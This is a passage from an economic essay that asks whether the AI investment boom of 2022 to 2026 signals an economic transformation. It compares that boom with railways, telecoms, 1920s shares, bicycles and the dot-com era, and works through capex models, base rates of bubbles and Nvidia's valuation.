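The builders were right that traffic would grow enormously, but they expected it too soon. A year's growth at the claimed rate took about three years and eight months at the actual rate, so traffic needed eleven years to reach the level that builders had planned for in three. The internet could still transform the economy on that schedule, but companies that owed interest every six months could not wait that long for the traffic to arrive.

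The claim also makes the spending weaker evidence than it looked. Many companies were digging trenches, but if they all relied on the same false number, a forecaster should count them as closer to one opinion than to many. WorldCom was well placed to know how fast traffic was growing, because it had its own records, but it also had strong reasons to want people to believe in rapid growth.

### What AI companies are spending

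Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled capital expenditure at the five companies that build most AI data centres. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
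| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Most of the 2026 forecasts come from the companies themselves, but none had issued formal guidance for 2027. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). If the other three companies kept to the forecasts in the table, the 2026 total would be about $795 billion.

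The $755 billion in the table equals 2.4% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the AI boom is larger relative to the economy, but still much smaller than the Railway Mania.

Some of this spending already shows up in economic growth. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analysis by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which found that companies' equipment investment would be shrinking without AI. Goldman Sachs expected AI-related spending to reach a yearly rate of $800 billion by the end of 2026, but to add only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to that year's GDP growth (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Forecasters should separate this effect from any transformation by AI, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody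 ever uses it.

The companies pay for much of the construction from the profits of their older businesses, but they also borrow. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February. Its reported spending excludes equipment that some customers pay for in advance and chips that they supply themselves. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Like calls on railway shares, those leases commit it to years of payments, even if its managers change their minds about AI.

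### From spending to growth

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies are not wasting their money and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending. The calculation goes like this:

1. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. AI equipment lasts about four years, so Wachter and Wachter assume it loses a quarter of its value each year. Spending $155 billion a year is then just enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion.
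2. Suppose the companies expand this stock to M times its old size in 2024 and only replace what wears out in the next three years. They spend 155 on the first year's wear, 620 × (M − 1) on the expansion, and 3 × 0.25 × 620 × M on later wear.
3. The table's figures for 2024 to 2027 add up to $2,452 billion. M therefore has to be about 2.7.
4. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. Productivity in the AI sector must therefore have risen 2.7 times too.
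5. The sector produced about 3% of GDP before the boom. Making it 2.7 times as large adds 1.7 × 3%, or about 5%, to GDP by 2030.

Five per cent is already far more than some economists expect. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. People can also check the 5% claim fairly soon, since the AI sector would have to produce almost $1.5 trillion more a year by the end of 2027 than before the boom.

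Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps in productivity, each as large as the first. They give one jump a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and another a 50% chance of arriving in 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average is about 26%, but most of that comes from the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. The spending figures provide no evidence for or against these chances. With a 10% chance each year, the average would be 8.5%.

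For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate the chance of another jump at about 4% a year. The S&P 500 paid a dividend of about 1% of its price in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives roughly that growth. If investors required only 5%, the chance would be about 2.3%. Like any calculation from share prices, the long-run forecast therefore depends on the return investors are assumed to require, and it isn't independent evidence from construction. It is also extremely uncertain. Even with no further jumps by 2030, AI's total contribution to GDP by 2050 ranges from 5% to 58% in the middle 80% of the model's simulations.

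The first step, from spending to the 5%, is less fragile. The 2027 estimate makes up 44% of the total, but if the companies only repeated their 2026 spending that year, M would still be about 2.4 and the extra GDP about 4%. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the spending is justified. Wachter and Wachter say that they are estimating the productivity gain that managers expect, and that managers may be wrong. The same method applied to telecoms companies in 1999 would have produced a large estimate of the productivity gain from fibre.

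Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* calls the companies' spending a good measure of their beliefs, though one that requires many assumptions. The measure is good only if the companies are building data centres because they expect them to be very productive, but they have other reasons to build.

### Other reasons to build

Suppose a company has a search business worth $2 trillion and sees a 10% chance that rivals with better AI will destroy it. If building data centres would prevent that, it is worth spending up to $200 billion on them, even if they never earn any new profit. Five companies in this position could spend $1 trillion just to keep the businesses they already have. Such spending would show that they take AI seriously, but not that they expect it to change the economy.

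Competing companies can also build too much when each hopes to win. If five companies each build enough to serve half the market, together they have two and a half times the capacity that customers need. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain is still large, from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. But this doesn't remove the problem, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will find its own data centres more valuable even if AI as a whole is no more productive.

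Cheap credit probably explains less. In the same model, a company that requires a 15% return on equipment that loses 25% of its value each year needs to earn 40 cents a year on every dollar invested. If it required only 10%, it would need 35 cents and would want about 22% more capital, which would reduce the implied productivity gain from 2.7 times to 2.2 times. Interest rates matter much more for long-lasting assets. For railway track that loses 2% of its value a year, the same fall in the required return would raise the amount of capital worth owning by 69%.

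Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers. In the 1990s Lucent and Nortel lent telecoms companies money to buy their equipment, and in September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has given up $3 billion of chips for a stake in the customer, so the deal is worthwhile if the stake is worth more than $3 billion. A forecaster who sees $10 billion of spending would overestimate how much anyone has bet. (If chips are scarce and the maker could have sold them to someone else for $10 billion, the bet really is that large.)

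### Spending and the date of AGI

More than seventy years after RAND made Alchian withdraw his memorandum, its researchers have considered a similar method for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models, describes technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The report points out that the companies have money at stake and that no earlier AI boom came close to this scale. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

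The size of the boom is weaker evidence about AGI than this comparison suggests. Victorian investors put a larger share of their economy into railways because they wanted dividends of 10%. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies that spend the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive, so neither the spending nor the claims independently confirm the other. They also mention that companies may be spending because they fear falling behind, or because a few very rich ones have no better use for their money.

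Even spending based on careful calculation may require little belief in AGI. Suppose a company is considering a $100 billion data centre that will earn $90 billion from ordinary products such as coding assistants, or $300 billion if AGI arrives before its chips wear out. The company can expect to break even if the chance of AGI is just under 5%. If ordinary products would earn $110 billion, it should build the data centre even if the chance is zero.

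What companies buy may be better evidence of their expected timelines than how much they spend. Chips that wear out in four years are useless to someone who expects AGI in 2040 and nothing profitable before then, so large purchases of chips suggest that buyers expect high revenue from some source soon. Land, buildings and power stations last much longer, so buying them is consistent with a wider range of expected dates. A forecaster would learn most from a company that used its own money to build far more than its ordinary products could plausibly pay for.

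### When a boom pays for its own prediction

All of this treats a boom as a sign of what people believe about the future, but a boom can also change that future. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that becomes permanently richer because investors overpay for AI companies.

The model builds on his argument that AI lowers interest rates by enriching people who save much of what they gain. As AI capital takes over work that people used to do, its owners become wealthier and accept lower returns. In the long run the return they require is

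ρ/(1 + θW),

where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 7% and θ is 1, owners require 3.5% when their wealth is 1 and 2.3% when it is 2. (The units are arbitrary.)

As a result, the economy can settle at either of two levels of AI capital. At the low level, owners are less wealthy and require high returns, so nobody wants to build much more. At the high level, owners are wealthy enough to accept low returns, so maintaining all that capital is worthwhile. A tipping point lies between the two levels. In Caballero's example, which uses illustrative numbers and not estimates, the tipping point is about 11% above the starting amount of capital, and the high level is about 33% above the starting amount.

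An economy that starts with little AI capital stays that way if investors value companies correctly, but overoptimism can move it out of that state. Investors who believe that capital will earn an extra x a year bid up its price, so companies build more. They gradually lower this estimate as returns disappoint. After t years, the extra return they expect has fallen to x/(1 + ht), where h measures how fast they learn. In Caballero's example, x starts at 5 percentage points and h is 0.05, so investors still expect an extra 3.3 points after ten years. If h were 0.5, they would expect 0.8 points.

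The outcome depends on whether companies install enough capital before investors lose their optimism. If companies do, share prices fall back but the capital stays. If they don't, prices crash and the economy slowly returns to where it began. In either case, the owners of capital bear the losses and wages never fall below their starting level, although workers' share of income shrinks if the boom succeeds. This result depends on the assumption that companies buy enough ordinary equipment alongside AI to keep workers productive.

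If Caballero is right, a boom in a useful technology makes transformation more likely even when investors' reasons for buying are wrong, so a transformation that follows a boom doesn't show that anyone foresaw it correctly. But optimism can't make up for a technology that doesn't work. Caballero assumes that AI can replace human labour, and if it can't, the richer long-run equilibrium in his model doesn't exist.

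Railways are the usual example of a boom that left something useful behind, but Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, found the historians William Quinn, John Turner and Odlyzko unconvinced that the Railway Mania was a good way to build them. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the network was inefficient, though he thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one. Victorian investors were willing to pay for railways before and after the Mania, so Britain might well have built many of the lines later without it. In Caballero's model, by contrast, the economy would never reach its richer state without the boom.

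AI data centres may leave less behind than railways did. In Caballero's illustration, capital loses 5% of its value a year, so about 60% of it would remain after ten years without new spending. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% a year, which would leave only about 6% over the same period. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but someone would have to keep replacing the chips, and investors might refuse to pay for that after a crash.

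## How often booms have picked out technologies that changed the economy

Investors who paid for railways in the 1840s and optical fibre in the 1990s were right that both would matter, even though many of them lost money. Two famous examples are not enough to establish premise 5, that investors' expectations are well founded. Investors may have been just as excited about technologies that changed very little, or may have ignored some that changed a great deal. A forecaster needs to count those cases as well as the ones investors got right.

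### American shares in the 1920s

In the 1920s, American factories were using more and more electricity, and households were buying their first radios. The S&P composite, an index of American shares, rose 64% between January 1928 and September 1929. By the summer of 1932 it was 77% below its September 1929 level, according to *The stock market bubble of 1929* (De Long and Shleifer, 1991).

Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the leading radio manufacturer, patent holder and broadcaster. Its share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932 (Goldfarb and Kirsch, *Bubbles and Crashes*, 2019). Someone who bought at the peak lost 97% in about three years. Even allowing for dividends, the price did not recover until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television. Buyers in 1929 were right that radio would be important. But according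 to Goldfarb and Kirsch, nobody knew in the early 1920s whether the money would come from broadcasting, radio sets or transmitters. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and RCA started broadcasting to sell more sets.

We can't tell from RCA's price alone whether investors in the 1920s were paying for technology or buying shares just because they were rising. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups*, studied companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939 and found that investors valued them much more in the 1920s than in the 1910s and responded to their quality. He concludes that innovation was an important driver of the boom. If the crash had corrected a mistake about inventions in particular, inventions should have lost value relative to factories and machines, but he found no significant relative decline.

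De Long and Shleifer argue that shares were nevertheless much too expensive. Their evidence comes from closed-end funds, which are companies that own shares in other companies. Investors can compare a fund's price with the market value of the shares it owns. Relative to that value, they report in the working paper, investors at the peak of the boom were willing to pay about 60% more for these funds than they did after the Second World War.

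Suppose investors normally pay $90 for a fund that holds $100 of shares. If they pay 60% more, they are paying $144 for shares that cost $100 on the same exchange. The buyers may have been paying for the managers' skill. But if investors require 8% a year and the fund pays out everything it earns, the managers would have to earn about 11.5% a year forever on the $100 of shares to justify that price.

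De Long and Shleifer estimate from these premiums that the shares in the S&P composite were at least 30% above fundamental value in late summer 1929. To do so, they also have to assume that the enthusiasm that inflated the funds' prices had inflated the prices of the shares the funds held. The premiums alone show only that people overpaid for the funds, much as they overpaid for Palm.

In *Was there a bubble in the 1929 Stock Market*, Rappoport and White used a different kind of evidence, the interest rates on loans for buying shares. If an investor borrows $60 to buy $100 of shares, the shares cover the loan unless they fall by more than 40%, so a lender who fears a crash will charge more. According to De Long and Shleifer, this method gives a similar estimate of the overpricing, although it assumes that lenders wanted no extra reward for risk. If they did want one, the same interest rates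 would imply less fear of a crash.

Harold Bierman of Cornell University thinks the market looked healthy before the 1929 crash. A group of 45 industrial shares traded at about 14 times earnings at the end of 1928 and a little over 15 times in 1929. Manufacturing output per worker and the use of electricity were both rising quickly. However, *Valuing AI* (Grantham 2026) puts the American market shortly before the crash at 32.6 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, compared with an average of 17.6 since 1880. The two ratios cover different companies, but most of the disagreement is probably about whether the high profits of 1929 were going to last, because Bierman's ratio is reassuring only if they were.

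Nicholas can be right, and so can De Long and Shleifer, because investors can judge patents correctly and still overpay for stocks. Suppose one company has excellent patents and is worth $60 a share, while another has ordinary ones and is worth $30. If both are overpriced by a third, they trade at $80 and $40, and investors still correctly value the first at twice the second. If a crash then halves both prices, the first still trades at twice the price of the second, so the value investors place on good patents relative to ordinary ones hasn't changed.

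The overpricing that De Long and Shleifer estimate also explains only a small part of the crash. A share that is 30% too expensive has to fall by 23% to reach fundamental value, and the index fell by 77%. Much of the rest presumably came from the Depression, which few buyers in 1929 expected. The losses therefore make investors look more wrong about technology than they were.

Comparing companies with one another doesn't remove every error, though. Using more than a million patents, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) found in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* that during bubbles, an invention raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although the invention hurt their profits. The researchers explain this with a model in which investors disagree about which companies will succeed.

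Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to its owner and costs competitors $6 million in lost profits, so the industry as a whole should gain $4 million in value. In a bubble, the owner's shares gain $14 million and the competitors' shares lose almost nothing, so the industry gains about $14 million. Someone could still use share prices to pick out the best inventor, as Alchian did with lithium, but using the industry's total gain to measure the invention's value would give about three and a half times the right answer.

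### Bicycles and arc lamps

William Quinn has studied the British bicycle boom of the 1890s, which followed a real improvement in a useful product. Bicycles by then had two wheels of the same size and air-filled tyres, which made them far safer and more comfortable than the old high-wheelers. Demand soared, and bicycle companies' shares more than tripled in the first five months of 1896. Promoters launched hundreds of new companies. Manufacturers were soon making more bicycles than they could sell at the old prices, and cheap American imports added to the supply. By the end of 1898 the shares had lost more than 70% of their peak value.

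People kept riding bicycles, and the lower prices let many more people buy one. Some of the manufacturers later made motorcycles and cars. But the bicycle did not change the growth or structure of the British economy the way railways had, so a forecaster who read the boom as a sign of transformation would have been wrong.

Investors could justify buying the shares without making that mistake. They only had to believe that many people would buy bicycles at a profitable price. False alarms of this kind should be common even if investors are good at predicting profits.

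Arc lighting is harder to classify. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps, which were far brighter than gas lights. A London company bought the British rights to his system, and its shares rose sevenfold, according to Grantham's essay. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with authorised capital of £9 million. The boom ended that spring, and arc lighting turned out to be uneconomic compared with gas.

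Whether the boom was a false alarm depends on the definition of the technology. Investors were wrong about the arc lamp but right about electric lighting, although they were early and had backed a version that lost. A forecaster who chooses the definition afterwards can turn almost any false alarm into a hit by making it broad enough.

Cleveland had the same lamps and plenty of public excitement, but no boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute this to the way people could invest. In Cleveland, a few wealthy locals put up the money, and the shares were rarely traded. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. Investors in both cities could see the same technology, so its eventual effect on the economy explains little of why London had a boom and Cleveland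 didn't.

Goldfarb and Kirsch also think the London boom did harm. After it collapsed, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a restrictive law, and London went without electric light well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it. This is the opposite of Caballero's model, in which overoptimism helps a useful technology spread.

### What people forecast for the internet

The internet clearly changed the economy, but many forecasts made during the boom were wrong about the timing. In 1999 the market-research company Forrester predicted that Americans would spend $184 billion a year shopping online by 2004. The US Census Bureau's estimate for 2004 was only about $70 billion, and its figure didn't pass $184 billion until 2011. The comparison is slightly unfair to Forrester because the Census Bureau leaves out most travel bookings, which such forecasts usually included. Even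 so, online shopping seems to have grown several years later than forecast, as internet traffic did.

Some claims were much further off. In 1996 the technology writer George Gilder predicted that within five years online learning would give the poorest children in American cities better opportunities than well-off suburban children had at the time. Sceptics also made bad predictions, such as Krugman's in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. (Chancellor quotes both in Grantham's essay.) The excited investors were closer to the truth than Krugman was.

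The online shop eToys had the right idea about retailing and still failed. In February 2000 it was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest toy retailer. Yet its sales for all of 1999 were about what Toys "R" Us sold in a day. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, said it was losing money on purpose to build its brand. eToys closed in March 2001. Toys "R" Us collapsed 17 or 18 years later, and Goldfarb and Kirsch note that people usually blame general retailers such as Amazon and Walmart.

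Investors who bought a broad basket of shares didn't depend on avoiding eToys, but they could still pay too much. According to Grantham, American shares lost 3.5% a year after inflation in the ten years from January 2000, which turned $100 into about $70 of purchasing power. That period started near a peak and ended soon after a financial crisis, so it makes returns look unusually bad. But the Nasdaq also took until January 2018 to regain its old peak after inflation. Shares in Cisco, which sold the equipment that the internet ran on, took until December 2025 to regain their March 2000 high, even without adjusting for inflation (Mint, 2026).

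Grantham's firm, GMO, had predicted in January 2000 that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the decade. The firm assumed that valuations and profit margins would return to their historical averages, so it didn't need an opinion about the internet. GMO has a reputation for pessimism, and investors remember its successes better than its failures. But on this forecast it came much closer to the actual result than anyone who thought a transformative technology guaranteed good returns.

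### Counting innovations

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so some researchers have tried to count how often bubbles accompany major innovations. Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. Using statistical tests on the share prices of the companies behind them, they found bubbles, meaning rapid rises followed by declines, in 73% of cases.

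More radical innovations had larger bubbles, which suggests that the size of a boom tells forecasters something about the technology. But bubbles were also larger when an innovation was more visible to the public at its launch, and when it created demand for other products, as smartphones did for apps (INFORMS, 2018). A forecaster who sees a very large boom therefore has to consider how much of it comes from publicity.

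On average, the companies' shares outperformed between the beginning and the end of the bubble, so someone who bought at the start and held on through the crash did well. This is some evidence for premise 5. However, the sample consists of innovations that people now consider major, and leaves out companies whose inventions seemed equally promising at the time but came to nothing. Including them would have lowered the average. The result is also weak evidence about how people who bought near the top did.

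The list depends on how innovations are defined. In an earlier version, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2014) identified only 16, which they called "epochal". Few economists would say that all 51 innovations on the later list transformed the economy, so 73% is only a rough guide to how often transformative technologies have booms.

Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 innovations from between 1850 and 1970 and looked for reasons why some had bubbles and others didn't. They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

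1. People are uncertain how companies will make money from the innovation, and which companies will do so.
2. Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend mainly on it.
3. There is a good story to tell about it, often helped by a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aircraft and airline companies sold shares to the public.
4. Inexperienced investors are entering the market.

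Very little on this list concerns how much a technology will eventually matter. Polyester and the laser had no boom and bust. Nor did insulin, Goldfarb and Kirsch found, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. (Insulin is a weaker example of a miss than it seems, because a drug can save a great many lives without changing the growth or structure of the economy.)

The telephone is a better example, at least in its first years. In mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Western Union, the leading telegraph company, then agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last of the shares sold for $600. The price rose twelvefold because investors had learned that Bell would not have to fight a powerful competitor, not because the telephone had become that much more useful. Most of the public couldn't have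 joined in, since just 12 people owned 56% of National Bell's shares. Share prices rose and fell later, but Goldfarb and Kirsch are unsure whether to call that a bubble.

They checked their four conditions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. That is a better test than explaining cases they had already studied. They acknowledge that some technologies met the conditions but had no bubble. But part of their conclusion about inexperienced investors follows from their definition of a bubble, which requires a boom and bust, a large number of new investors arriving at the same time, and an identifiable story. Bubbles in this sense will always involve inexperienced investors, whatever caused prices to rise.

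Both counts start with innovations already known to be important, which is the larger problem for a forecaster. They can help estimate how often an important innovation has a boom, but not how often an unimportant one does. Greenwood, Shleifer and You started with booms instead. About half of the steep rises they studied ended in a crash, but returns afterwards were not unusually low on average, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. This count doesn't show how often booms are false alarms, though, because many of the industries had no important new technology, and even technologies that proved important, such as railways and the internet, had crashes.

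### Which booms people remember

No complete list of technology booms exists, so people rely on the ones they remember. They remember the Railway Mania partly because railways turned out to be important. People are much less likely to write a book about a boom in the shares of companies whose product nobody uses any more.

Suppose that 100 new technologies seemed capable of transforming the economy, and 10 of them did. Eight of those 10 had booms, and so did 54 of the other 90. That makes 62 booms, of which 8, or 13%, picked out a transformative technology. Now suppose historians write about all 8 of those booms but only 6 of the other 54. Someone who reads all the histories will find 14 booms, of which 8, or 57%, picked out a transformative technology.

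Pástor and Veronesi describe a related problem in their model, where investors can't predict the bubbles that historians later observe. Their examples include the electronics boom of the early 1960s and the biotechnology boom of the early 1980s. Electronics clearly changed the economy. Biotechnology has produced many valuable drugs, but its effect on overall economic growth is hard to see. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether it changed the economy, and in a short list of booms, a few such disagreements would change the share of successes a lot.

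### How much a boom should change a forecast

The example of 100 technologies can be turned into a rule for updating a forecast. Before seeing any share prices, a forecaster puts the chance that a technology will be transformative at 10%. She thinks that 80% of transformative technologies have booms, and 60% of the others. When a boom arrives, the chance becomes

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62,

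or about 13%. The boom has told her very little. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a boom is if the technology will be transformative than if it won't, is 80/60, or about 1.3. If no boom had come, she should have cut her estimate to about 5%.

The 80% is close to the 73% that Sorescu and colleagues found for major innovations, but the 60% is purely illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on it:

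| Booms among technologies that do not transform the economy | Likelihood ratio | Chance of transformation after a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 5% | 16 | 64% |

The bottom row doesn't fit a starting chance of 10%. Most inventions never have a boom, but most also have nowhere near a 10% chance of transforming the economy. Suppose the forecaster starts with 10,000 inventions, including the 100 promising ones, and none of the extra 9,900 has a boom or transforms anything. A boom is now about 148 times as likely for a transformative technology as for any other. But the starting chance has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, so the chance after a boom is still 8 in 62, or 13%. Combining the 10% for promising technologies with the likelihood ratio for all inventions would wrongly give about 94%.

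Chow and colleagues define transformative AI strictly, as AI that causes 30% growth or human extinction. No past technology has done either, so these numbers can't be estimated for it from past booms. Railways, electricity and the internet would all count as false alarms by that definition. Forecasters have to guess how share prices would behave before such an outcome.

A boom is better evidence of transformation when it has features that would be unlikely in a false alarm. One such feature is a fall in the share prices of companies that the technology would displace. Haddad and colleagues found that competitors' shares usually hardly move during bubbles, even when those competitors will lose profits. If the shares do fall, investors may be thinking harder about what the technology will do. Suppose such falls accompany half of the booms in transformative technologies and a fifth of the others.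 Of the 62 booms in the example, those with such falls would include 4 in transformative technologies and about 11 in others, so the chance of transformation would rise from 13% for all booms to 27% for these.

Sales can also be evidence, if customers pay enough to cover the seller's costs. eToys's sales growth was weak evidence because the company was losing money to attract shoppers. If profitable sales grow fast in 70% of the booms that lead to transformation and 35% of the others, seeing such growth would raise the chance that a boom will lead to transformation from 13% to 23%.

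Publicity and easy access to shares can produce a boom in an unimportant technology, so a boom without them is stronger evidence that the technology is transformative. Suppose a forecaster is assessing an industrial process that few inexperienced investors have bought into and the public has barely heard of. If 40% of transformative technologies of this kind have booms and only 10% of non-transformative ones do, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a boom raises an initial 10% chance that the process is transformative to 31%. This case is more like Lithium Corp. in 1954 than an internet company in 1999.

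Combining the fall in the old companies' share prices with the growth in the new companies' sales would raise the chance to about 43%, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they often won't be. If investors sold shares in the old companies because they had read about the new companies' sales, the fall in share prices adds little to what the forecaster already knew from the sales figures.

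## The AI share boom and the fall of autumn 2026

A boom is better evidence that a technology will transform the economy when sales are profitable and growing fast, as they have been in the AI boom. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, made a profit of about $4.4 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

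Nvidia's share price also rose, but by less than its profits. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) puts the price at roughly $18 in January 2023. The stock closed at $238.90 on October 5, 2026, which made the company worth about $5.8 trillion (finanzen.at, *Nvidia Is About 4% From Becoming the First $6 Trillion Company*, 2026). The price had multiplied by 13, while yearly profits, at the latest quarter's rate, had multiplied by about 60, so Nvidia's P/E fell from about 100 to about 22.

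In the earlier example, a share that cost 100 times earnings was worth buying if earnings rose thirteenfold in ten years. Nvidia's earnings rose about sixtyfold in less than four years, so buyers who looked reckless at the start of 2023 had, if anything, expected too little. The comparison makes Nvidia's growth look somewhat more impressive than it was, because 2022 was a poor year for the company. Nvidia is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, like Amazon among the dot-com companies.

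Analysts disagreed about whether American shares were expensive. In August 2026 *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, noted that the S&P 500 was close to its highest price ever relative to its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The same month, *Reality check for artificial intelligence*, by the asset manager Vontobel, put the valuations of American technology companies at only 49% of their dot-com peak, using Vontobel's own version of the price-to-earnings ratio.

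Both can be right. Suppose a share costs $100 and the company earned $1 a share for nine years and then $5 in the tenth. The share trades at 20 times its latest earnings, but at 71 times its ten-year average of $1.40. The better guide depends on whether the $5 will last. In early October analysts expected the S&P 500's quarterly profits to be more than 30% higher than a year before, largely because of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record high close as investors focus on earnings*. Anyone who thought those profits were temporary had good reason to prefer the ten-year average.

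### What Nvidia's price implied

Nvidia's shares reached their highest close, about $240, on October 6. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* reports that the company earned $2.70 a share in the quarter that ended later that month. That is $10.80 at a yearly rate. The table applies the earlier formula to Nvidia at its October high and November low, and to Cisco in March 2000. The calculations exclude dividends and use an assumed P/E of 20 in ten years' time.

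| | P/E | Implied growth if investors require 10% a year | Implied growth if they require 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia at $240, October 6, 2026 | 22 | 11% a year | 16% a year |
| Nvidia at $126, November 20, 2026 | 12 | 4% a year | 9% a year |
| Cisco, March 2000 | 148 | 34% a year | 40% a year |

Even at its peak, Nvidia needed far less growth than Cisco had. (Investors on October 6 had not yet seen the quarter's results, which beat expectations, so the P/E on the profits they expected was slightly higher than 22.)

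But 11% a year is fast growth for a company that already earns $261 billion. After ten years, its profits would be about $750 billion a year. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, so it would need annual sales of about $1.3 trillion, more than the five largest builders of data centres were expected to spend on everything in 2027. If competition cut its profit margin to 30%, it would need about $2.5 trillion. The share price was reasonable only if Nvidia's customers kept increasing their spending and kept paying prices that gave it unusually high margins.

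To justify its November share price, Nvidia had to increase its profits by only 50% over ten years. Analysts expected earnings per share to rise by 66% in one year, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026). Investors who would pay no more than $126 a share must have disbelieved the analysts, required a very high return, or expected profits to fall after a few good years.

Nvidia's profits could fall even if AI succeeds, because it sells equipment to companies that are still adding capacity. Suppose its customers own 4 million chips and a quarter wear out each year. If the customers replace those and add 2 million more, they buy 3 million chips that year. If they then decide that 6 million is enough, they need only 1.5 million a year, as replacements. Nvidia's sales halve, although its customers are running 50% more chips than before. Investors could therefore believe strongly in AI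 and still put a low price on Nvidia's shares, if they expect the construction boom to end before the technology's effects do.

### Tests for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices, without estimating what a share is worth. Sarkar and Wells applied a test of this kind to twelve large technology and chip companies. In its simplest form, the test assumes that

price today = δ × price yesterday + a random shock.

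If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, and yesterday's price gives no reason to expect a rise. If δ is 1.002, a $100 share rises by 20 cents a day on average and a $200 share by 40 cents, which compounds to about 65% a year. Statisticians call such a price explosive. Earlier versions of the test often wrongly classified prices as explosive during periods of large swings, so Sarkar and Wells allow for changes in volatility. They also use different thresholds for the start and end of an episode.

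The older method classified eleven of the twelve companies as explosive between 2022 and 2026. The new one picked out six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chipmaker TSMC. Alphabet, Micron and TSMC were still in explosive episodes when the data ended in spring 2026. The Nasdaq as a whole had no explosive episodes between 2020 and 2026, but the same test finds a long one in the 1990s.

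Sarkar and Wells call these episodes bubbles, but the test uses only prices, so it can't show whether prices were above fundamental value. If a company's profits grow explosively, so will the fair price of its shares. Sarkar and Wells date the start of Nvidia's episode to November 2023, after surprisingly good earnings, as one would expect if investors were responding to profits.

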